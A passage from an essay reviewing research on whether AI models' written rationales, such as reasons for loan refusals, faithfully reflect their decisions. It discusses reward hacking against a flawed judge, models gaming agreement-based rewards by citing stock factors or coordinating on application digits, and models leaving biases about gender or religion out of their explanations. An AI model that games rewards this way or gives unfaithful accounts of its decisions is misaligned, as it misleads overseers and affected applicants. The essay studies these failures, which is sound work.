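The paper calls a judge that is right for the wrong reasons an example of "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means a model pretends to share its developers' goals to get through training. The experiments show only right verdicts with reasons that differ from the human ones, which can happen without any intention to deceive.

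In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report similar results from a separate project. They measured the share of correct verdicts whose reasons failed to match a reference. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, training on verdicts alone raised this share from 40.0% to 46.9% on HelpSteer3, and rewarding the reasons as well lowered it to 29.2%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, training on verdicts alone changed the share very little, from 45.8% to 44.6%, so such training doesn't always make the reasons worse.

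Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for this dataset by merging several human annotators' comments, and it also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. It had the lowest mismatch rate of all the models, at 5.6%, followed by GPT-5 at 11.7%. Some of that lead probably comes from Gemini comparing its own reasons with lists it had written, so the measure partly rewards resemblance to Gemini.

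Lai and colleagues also compared two judges that had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.1% and 74.7%, but mismatch rates of 40.0% and 59.0%. They used each judge as the reward for training another model. The model trained with the first judge improved, while the one trained with the second earned increasingly high rewards as its performance on other tests collapsed. Two judges are too few to show that the judges' reasons caused the difference, but the result is what one would expect if the second judge had been rewarding superficial features.

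### Rewarding models for agreeing with each other

Human reasons are expensive to collect, so a developer might be tempted to reward two models for citing the same factors as each other. An older study shows that agreement between explanations can be a useful training target under the right conditions. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained small neural networks on tables of data about bank marketing, house prices and electricity. The networks minimized

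(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two attribution methods

where λ sets how much the agreement matters. Disagreement depended on the correlations between the two methods' scores for the features, and on the correlations between their rankings.

With λ at 0.5, the two methods' pairwise rank agreement on the housing data rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods whose agreement the training did not reward, from 56% to 79% for LIME and a gradient method called SmoothGrad. This second result is more convincing because the training directly rewarded agreement between the first pair. On the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

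The researchers worried that training for agreement might have made the explanations uninformative. To check, they added random features that could not help with the predictions. On the electricity data, such a feature appeared in LIME's top five 11.8% of the time after normal training and 9.1% of the time after training for agreement. Choosing five features at random would have included one more than 98% of the time. The attributions had therefore not become arbitrary, though the test can't show that they were correct.

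This worked under conditions that would not hold for two language models. The networks still had to predict accurately, and the attribution methods were fixed formulas, so the only way to make the methods agree was to change the network they described. A language model writes its own rationale and can change it without changing how it decides.

If the score rewarded only agreement, the easiest way for both models to score well would be to cite the same five factors every time. People have found the same shortcut in the ESP Game, where two players see the same image and score by typing the same label. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, point out that this scoring encourages obvious labels. They built a program that plays without using the image, by predicting the next label from the ones already assigned.

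Language models do something similar when they are rewarded for agreeing with their own most common answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained this way on science questions. It eventually answered 0 to both a question about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel, even though its written reasoning had reached the correct answer to each. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), an even smaller model mostly settled on the same letter for different multiple-choice questions. These experiments rewarded agreement on answers rather than on cited factors, but the incentive is the same.

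Building a shuffled baseline into the reward would remove the benefit of giving the same list every time. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) analyses a scheme of this kind for paying people when nobody can check their answers. A person earns 1 if their answer matches someone else's on the same task, and loses 1 if their answer to one task matches the other person's answer to a different task.

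Suppose two models report whether missed payments were a reason for each refusal. Both answer yes in 40% of cases and both answer no in 30%. They split the remaining 30% evenly, with each model giving the only yes in half of them, so each answers yes 55% of the time. They agree on 70% of cases. When their answers are taken from different cases, they agree 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, of the time, so the average score is 0.70 − 0.505, or about 0.20. If both always answered yes, they would agree every time whether the cases were the same or different, and the score would be 0.

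Shnayder and colleagues prove that, in a more general version of the scheme, no strategy scores higher than honest reporting and ignoring the task always scores lower. They assume that the participants have nothing else to coordinate on, but two models reading the same application could coordinate on many of its details. For example, they could pick one of ten lists of factors based on the last digit of the application number. Their lists would always match on the same application and would match only 10% of the time on different applications if the ten lists had no factors in common. Models might not discover this trick, but they could easily learn to cite whichever fields contain the largest numbers.

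The safeguards in this section and the earlier ones would hold up very differently against the two strategies:

| Safeguard | Same five factors every time | Factors chosen by the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for list length | fails | fails |
| One-to-one matching | fails | fails |
| No credit for vague reasons | fails | fails |
| Rarity weights fixed before training | fails if the five factors used to be rare | fails |
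| Rarity weights updated during training | works | fails |
| Shuffled baseline | works | fails |
| Comparison with human reasons | works | works |

Models could also agree on a wrong reason without any such trick. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most common answer pushes a model towards always giving the answer it already favours for each question, right or wrong. Since that answer can differ from question to question, a shuffled baseline would not reveal the problem. If both models started out slightly inclined to attribute a certain kind of refusal to the loan size, training could make them do so consistently, and the reason they shared would look specific to the case.

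Human reasons are the only safeguard in the table that stops both strategies, because the people who wrote them take no part in the models' agreement. A lender wouldn't need them for every application. It could have loan officers write their own reasons for a random sample, much like a proposal Shnayder and colleagues mention to check a random fraction of reports against the truth. The models must not be able to tell which applications are in the sample, or they could give careful reasons for those and stock factors for the rest.

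## What the score shows about how decisions are made

Suppose two models refuse the same applicant, and both rationales cite the debt-to-income ratio, missed payments and nothing else. Their overlap is 1. A lender might conclude that the models judge applicants in the same way, but that conclusion combines three claims:

- The rationales cite the same factors.
- The cited factors influenced the decisions.
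- The models reached their decisions in the same way.

Overlap measures only whether the rationales cite the same factors. Three imaginary models show how the other claims can fail. Model X refuses anyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 45% or at least two missed payments. Model Y refuses only people with both problems. Model Z refuses everyone from the applicant's postcode. All three cite the same two factors, but they respond differently when the application changes:

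| Change to the application | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Debt-to-income ratio falls to 30% | refuses | approves | refuses |
| No missed payments | refuses | approves | refuses |
| Both changes | approves | approves | refuses |

Neither cited factor affected Z's decision. X and Y used the factors they cited but combined them differently, so an applicant who fixes one problem would get a loan from Y but not from X. The rationales are identical, so comparing them can't reveal these differences. A researcher has to change the application and ask the models again, which is a simple kind of intervention study.

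### Changing one factor at a time

Pawar and colleagues ran interventions in their advisor and risk tasks, using 100 synthetic client profiles and 100 synthetic prompts. The eight models were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. Each model chose an advisor or gave a risk score from 1 to 5, and ranked the three factors that had most influenced its answer.

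The researchers then calculated two scores for each factor:

- **Necessity** is the share of answers that change when only that factor changes. In a client profile, the factor took the most different permitted value, so the lowest income bracket became the highest. In a prompt, the researchers deleted the risky passage.
- **Sufficiency** is the share of answers that stay the same when that factor remains and the others disappear. The other 17 client fields became "unknown", but the list of advisors stayed. In a prompt, the ordinary request stayed and the other risky passages were deleted.

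Each score came from three trials. In the imaginary model X, both cited factors would have a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. In Y, both would have a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, and in Z, both would have a necessity and a sufficiency of 0.

The table shows the Spearman correlation between the models' stated order and these scores, and how often an uncited factor scored higher than the lowest-scoring of the three cited factors.

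| | Advisor task | Risk task |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Uncited factor scored higher on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Uncited factor scored higher on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A random order would give an average correlation of 0, so the rankings contain some information. But swapping two neighbours in a list of three gives 0.5, and the advisor rankings averaged below that. The correlations also differed widely between models. On necessity in the risk task, Haiku 4.5 had a correlation of 0.014 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had 0.711.

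The 58% comes from a harsh test, which compares the best of 15 uncited factors with the worst of three cited ones. With only three trials per factor, the larger group is also more likely to contain a high score by chance. Random choices would probably do worse. Without ties, three factors picked at random from 18 would be the top three once in 816 attempts on average, but ties were common, so the true chance level is unclear. Rates were lower in the risk task partly because a prompt contained at most four risks, which left few to omit.

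On average, changing the first-ranked client factor changed the recommended advisor 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the second and 48% for the third. Changing the strongest uncited factor did so 70% of the time. The three cited factors had an average necessity of 0.584, and the three strongest uncited ones had 0.561. The uncited figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked those factors after seeing their scores. Still, a rationale that named three different factors could have described the decision almost as well.

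Models could cite similar factors and still omit stronger ones. In the advisor task, the four GPT-5.4 settings produced unusually similar lists, but 76% of responses without reasoning omitted a factor with higher sufficiency, compared with 40% at the highest reasoning effort.

The scores depend on the intervention as well as the model. In a smaller test on two Claude models, the researchers replaced a risky passage with another of the same kind, such as one jailbreak attempt with another. The risk score still changed about 31% of the time, whichever of the three cited risks they replaced. Across all eight models, deleting the third-ranked risk changed the score only 22% of the time. Some of the measured necessity may therefore reflect sensitivity to wording.

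Ranking the same cited factors by necessity and by sufficiency also gave different results, with average correlations of only 0.18 to 0.35 in the advisor task. Shanklin and colleagues describe a similar problem with formal measures of faithfulness, which can rank the same two explanations differently. The factors that influenced a decision therefore don't form a single list that every good rationale should match.

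### Deleting clinical concepts

Bolla and colleagues found that models shared few cited concepts even when they agreed on an exam answer. They also tested whether the cited concepts affected the answers. After a model answered a question and cited its key concepts, they deleted the mentions of one concept from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts met this test for being causal, with rates from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for DeepSeek-R1.

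This figure could be too high, because some answers would have changed anyway. If a model gives its most common answer in seven runs out of ten, two runs on an unaltered question will disagree at least 42% of the time. The score doesn't subtract these changes. The researchers also count "DiGeorge Syndrome" as causal in their worked example, a case about a newborn, but the printed summary of the case doesn't mention the syndrome, so it is unclear what they deleted.

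The figure could also be too low, because other clues may lead to the same answer. If a question about a heart attack mentions chest pain, an abnormal heart trace and a raised blood marker, deleting any one of them would still leave the diagnosis obvious.

These two errors might explain the study's most surprising results. Concepts cited for correct answers passed less often than those cited for wrong ones (21.2% against 39.8%), and the more consistently a model answered a question, the fewer of its concepts passed (a correlation of −0.466). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach easy answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But easy questions may contain more clues than the models need, while answers to hard questions may vary from run to run, whatever is deleted. Asking each unaltered question again would show how much of the pattern comes from this variation.

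When the researchers compared only the concepts that had passed, the average Jaccard index between models was 0.042, about half the index for all cited concepts. Filtering the lists would lower the index in any case, so the drop does not by itself show that the models relied on different things. If two models cited five identical concepts and each concept had an independent 23.3% chance of passing each model's test, the index would fall from 1 to about 0.13. The same calculation gives about 0.02 when it starts from the study's actual overlap. The observed 0.042 is higher, so shared concepts may have tended to matter to both models or to neither. How the researchers scored pairs in which no concept passed could also affect the result.

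### When several factors would each be enough

In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds that neither rock broke it. An outcome with more causes than it needs is called overdetermined. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the example to argue that research on the inner parts of neural networks systematically misses redundant causes. The same problem affects any intervention study with many simultaneous causes, including one that deletes factors from a loan application.

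Testing sufficiency as well as necessity helps with the bottle, since each rock is enough alone. It doesn't always help. Suppose a lender's model adds up points and refuses any application that scores 5 or more:

| Factor | Points | Total without this factor | Total with only this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Short time in current job | 2 | 7 | 2 |
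| Loan size | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Steady income | −1 | 10 | −1 |

The application scores 9, so the model refuses it. Removing any one factor leaves the total at 6 or more, so every factor has a necessity of 0. No factor reaches 5 alone, so every factor has a sufficiency of 0. By both tests, no factor appears to have influenced the decision.

Lawyers have the same difficulty with the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* discusses an alternative that Richard Wright proposed in 1985, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. In the points example, missed payments and loan size together score exactly 5, which is enough for refusal, and neither is enough without the other, so both are causes. The debt-to-income ratio and the short time in the job form another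 such pair, so all four adverse factors count as causes.

Finding these sets takes more interventions, because eighteen client features form 153 pairs and 816 groups of three, and each would need several trials. When a model reports a probability, measuring how much each change moves it takes fewer trials. Removing the missed payments might lower the probability of refusal from 99% to 90% without changing the decision. Mueller notes that causes inside a network often add up like this, so each one is detectable, and that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But a yes-or-no decision hides the individual effects whenever their total is well past the threshold.

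Credit data probably contain a lot of redundancy. *IDEA* (2026) describes a system that makes predictions from factors proposed by a language model. Its developers removed one factor at a time and retrained the system. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% to 3.2%, depending on the dataset, and they attribute the small loss to correlated factors compensating for the missing one. On German credit data, removing employment stability caused the largest loss, 8.4%. These figures measure accuracy across many applicants rather than the cause of one refusal, but they suggest that a single application often contains the same unfavorable information in several forms.

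### Interpreting low overlap

When a decision is overdetermined, two rationales can differ without disagreeing. In the points example, the factors in rationale A add up to 8, and those in rationale B add up to 7 after a point is subtracted for steady income. Either list is enough for refusal, although their Jaccard index is only 0.40. A rationale that cited only the debt-to-income ratio and the new job would have an overlap of 0 with one that cited missed payments and loan size, but both would be accurate accounts of the same rule.

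Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a way to find such lists for conventional prediction programs. The method masks features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss weakens the prediction least. It then unmasks them in reverse order until there are just enough to restore the decision. It sets that group aside and repeats the search until the remaining features no longer support the decision. In one beer review, it found three separate groups of words, each enough on its own for a neural network to predict a good aroma rating.

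Even this method can miss sufficient groups. In the points example, it would start with the debt-to-income ratio and missed payments, find the remaining factors too weak, and stop. It would not report the new job or the loan size, although each belongs to a sufficient pair.

There may be no fact about which group of factors is the real explanation for a decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two parts of a program each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. The parts are interchangeable, so no rule that treats them alike can choose one over the other. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) compares two kinds of attribution method. SHAP-style methods divide credit among all contributing features, while others look for the smallest sufficient group, and the two can give different answers even for a trivial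 program. Human experts also choose from more reasons than they cite, so low overlap between reviewers of the same paper doesn't mean that any of them were wrong.

Some pairs of rationales do contradict each other, and a study should count them separately:

- The rationales give the same factor opposite directions for the same applicant.
- They state incompatible facts, such as debt-to-income ratios of 48% and 30%.
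- One dismisses a factor that the other relies on.
- Each claims that a different factor was the only reason, or the main one.

Rationales A and B contain none of these. The late payments are "the main worry" in B, and nothing in A indicates which factor matters most. If the debt-to-income ratio were the main worry in A, the two rationales would conflict even though they both cite these two factors. The Jaccard index can't detect that conflict, and it penalizes harmless differences, such as B's mention of the loan size.

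When two lists merely differ, a researcher can test each as a whole. The researcher keeps only the factors in A, marks everything else as unknown and checks whether the model still refuses, then does the same for B. If the model refuses both times, A and B are probably two sufficient selections from a longer list of reasons. If it refuses only with A, B is missing something that mattered. Pawar and colleagues instead averaged the scores of individual factors in a set, which can miss sets whose factors are weak alone but sufficient together.

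### Interpreting high overlap

High overlap can mean that two models rely on the same factors, but it can also mean that their rationales leave out the same ones. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) looked for factors that influence decisions without appearing in the written reasoning. A language model proposed candidate factors, such as an applicant's gender or the formality of the writing, and edited the inputs to strengthen or remove each one. The study then tested whether approvals shifted by more than chance. It counted a factor as unmentioned if the model being tested cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

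On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, five of the seven models favoured women by about two or three percentage points, mostly without mentioning it in their rationales. Both Gemma models favoured formal writing, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. If two of these models cited only income and debts, their rationales could overlap perfectly, and their shared preference would not affect the score.

In one example from the study, two versions of an application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. Both explanations cited the same debt-to-income ratio, as too great a concern in the refusal and as outweighed by the applicant's strengths in the approval. Neither cited religion. A comparison that ignored direction would record agreement on the ratio. Across all the applications, members of minority religions had an approval rate 3.7 points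 higher. That average difference is strong evidence of an effect, but the model responded to each version only once, so this reversal could have been random.

Rationales can also stay the same when the evidence behind a decision changes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from forecasting questions and compared the results with repeated runs on the full set. Changes in the forecast correlated only weakly with changes in the reasoning (0.215). In 460 cases, removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning showed no change. In those 107 cases, the rationales from before and after the removal would agree closely, even though the missing article had affected the forecast.

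#### Shared habits

Models trained on much of the same text may have learned the same ideas about what a good reason looks like. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, and suggests overlapping web text as one cause. Two models could then explain loan refusals with the same stock phrases, even if they had processed the application differently. A shuffled baseline would correct for phrases that appear in every refusal, but not for phrases that both models use for a particular kind of applicant.

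Studies of shared errors suggest the same conclusion, though they compare models' answers rather than the factors they cite. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the provider made little difference for language models used as judges, so choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. These correlations probably exaggerate the models' similarity, because even unrelated forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when an outcome surprises them both.

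#### Factors that sound important

A model may cite a factor because its name suggests it should matter. In Pawar and colleagues' risk task, models cited jailbreak attempts more often than any other risk present in a prompt, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the score.

Two financial studies from 2025 compared small open-weight models' statements about each factor with the factor's SHAP values, calculated by running the same model on altered inputs. The broader study, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), tested four models on predicting bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of financial licences. The researchers asked each model whether a factor would have a positive, negative or neutral impact, then checked whether higher values of the factor went with higher SHAP values. The stated direction matched for 25%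 to 50% of factors, depending on the model, compared with the third expected from guessing. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, the range was 29% to 57%.

The researchers suggest that the models were responding to words such as "cash" and "profit" in the feature names. Replacing the names with neutral codes, as they propose, would be a good test, but they don't report trying it. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. They asked about a feature's impact on "the classification task", and for bankruptcy a "positive" impact could mean making bankruptcy more likely, being good for the company or being useful for the prediction. A model could therefore fail even if its account of its own behaviour was accurate under a different reading.

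The other study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), used a clearer question. It had three models estimate the chance that LendingClub borrowers would repay. All three said that a high debt-to-income ratio counts against an application. The SHAP values matched this statement for Llama and Qwen, but in Gemma, high ratios appeared to raise the predicted chance of repayment. A comparison of the models' statements would find that all three cited the same factor in the same direction, and would be wrong about how Gemma behaved.

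The study also compared the language models with LightGBM, a conventional prediction program trained on the loan data. Their most important features were largely the same, including the loan's grade, the borrower's income and the interest rate. But higher interest rates raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment and lowered the language models'. Among LightGBM's ten most important features, the loan grade ranked first for all three language models and last for LightGBM. LightGBM relied instead on the sub-grade, which contains the same information in finer steps, so part of this difference comes from the overlap between the two features rather than from how the models assess risk.

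Both studies asked models how a factor works in general, not why they made a particular decision. A model that is wrong about the general effect could still be right about one applicant. The models were also small, with three to nine billion parameters, and are now old, so larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and the larger ones succeeded more often. Prompting them with a rationale made the edits more like the ones people would choose but less effective at changing the decision. Prompts that make rationales look more sensible may therefore raise their overlap with human reasons while making them less faithful.

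#### Repeating the same mistake

High overlap between runs of one model shows that the model is consistent, but it can still be wrong. Riasat's gene-selection study from March 2026 illustrates this, although Riasat compared the selected genes rather than the reasons for selecting them. Each model repeated its own selection of 20 genes in every run. The Jaccard index between that selection and a reference list from a standard statistical analysis was 1.00 for Gemini 3, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. In a related ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

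Claude's invented names are clear errors, but GPT-5.2's low score is more debatable. It matched five of the 20 reference genes, not many more than the three expected by chance. However, the reference ranked genes only by statistical significance, while the prompt also asked the models to consider effect size. GPT-5.2 may have followed the instructions more closely than the reference did, so its differences from the reference are not necessarily mistakes. Gemini's perfect score suggests that it largely ignored effect size.

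### Why measure overlap at all

The main practical argument for overlap is that it requires few model runs. Comparing two rationales takes two runs, plus extracting and matching the factors. Testing one client in the advisor task took 108 further runs, because each of 18 factors needed three trials for necessity and three for sufficiency. The SHAP calculation in the LendingClub study took about 440 runs per loan, even with an efficient method.

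Measuring overlap also requires no access to the model's internals. Simple interventions don't either, but they require altering the input and running the same model again. An auditor who has only a lender's old refusal letters can't do that, and the model that wrote them may no longer be available. The auditor can still compare the letters sent to applicants in similar circumstances. The same method works on letters written by loan officers, whose decisions nobody can rerun.

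The strongest argument is that conflicting rationales leave the people who receive them unsure what to fix. If two letters about the same application would lead to different plans, the applicant has this problem whether both lists of reasons are accurate, both are invented, or only one is accurate. A causal test could miss the problem, because both letters would pass if each gave sufficient reasons.

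The cited factors do carry some information about how models decide. In the advisor task, the factors that models cited most often generally had the most influence, with a correlation of 0.90 between citation frequency and necessity across the 18 features. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation helped people predict its answers to altered questions, though the size of the benefit depended on the type of alteration. Changes in what a model cites are therefore worth noticing, and a score that is easy to compute can show which cases deserve more demanding tests.
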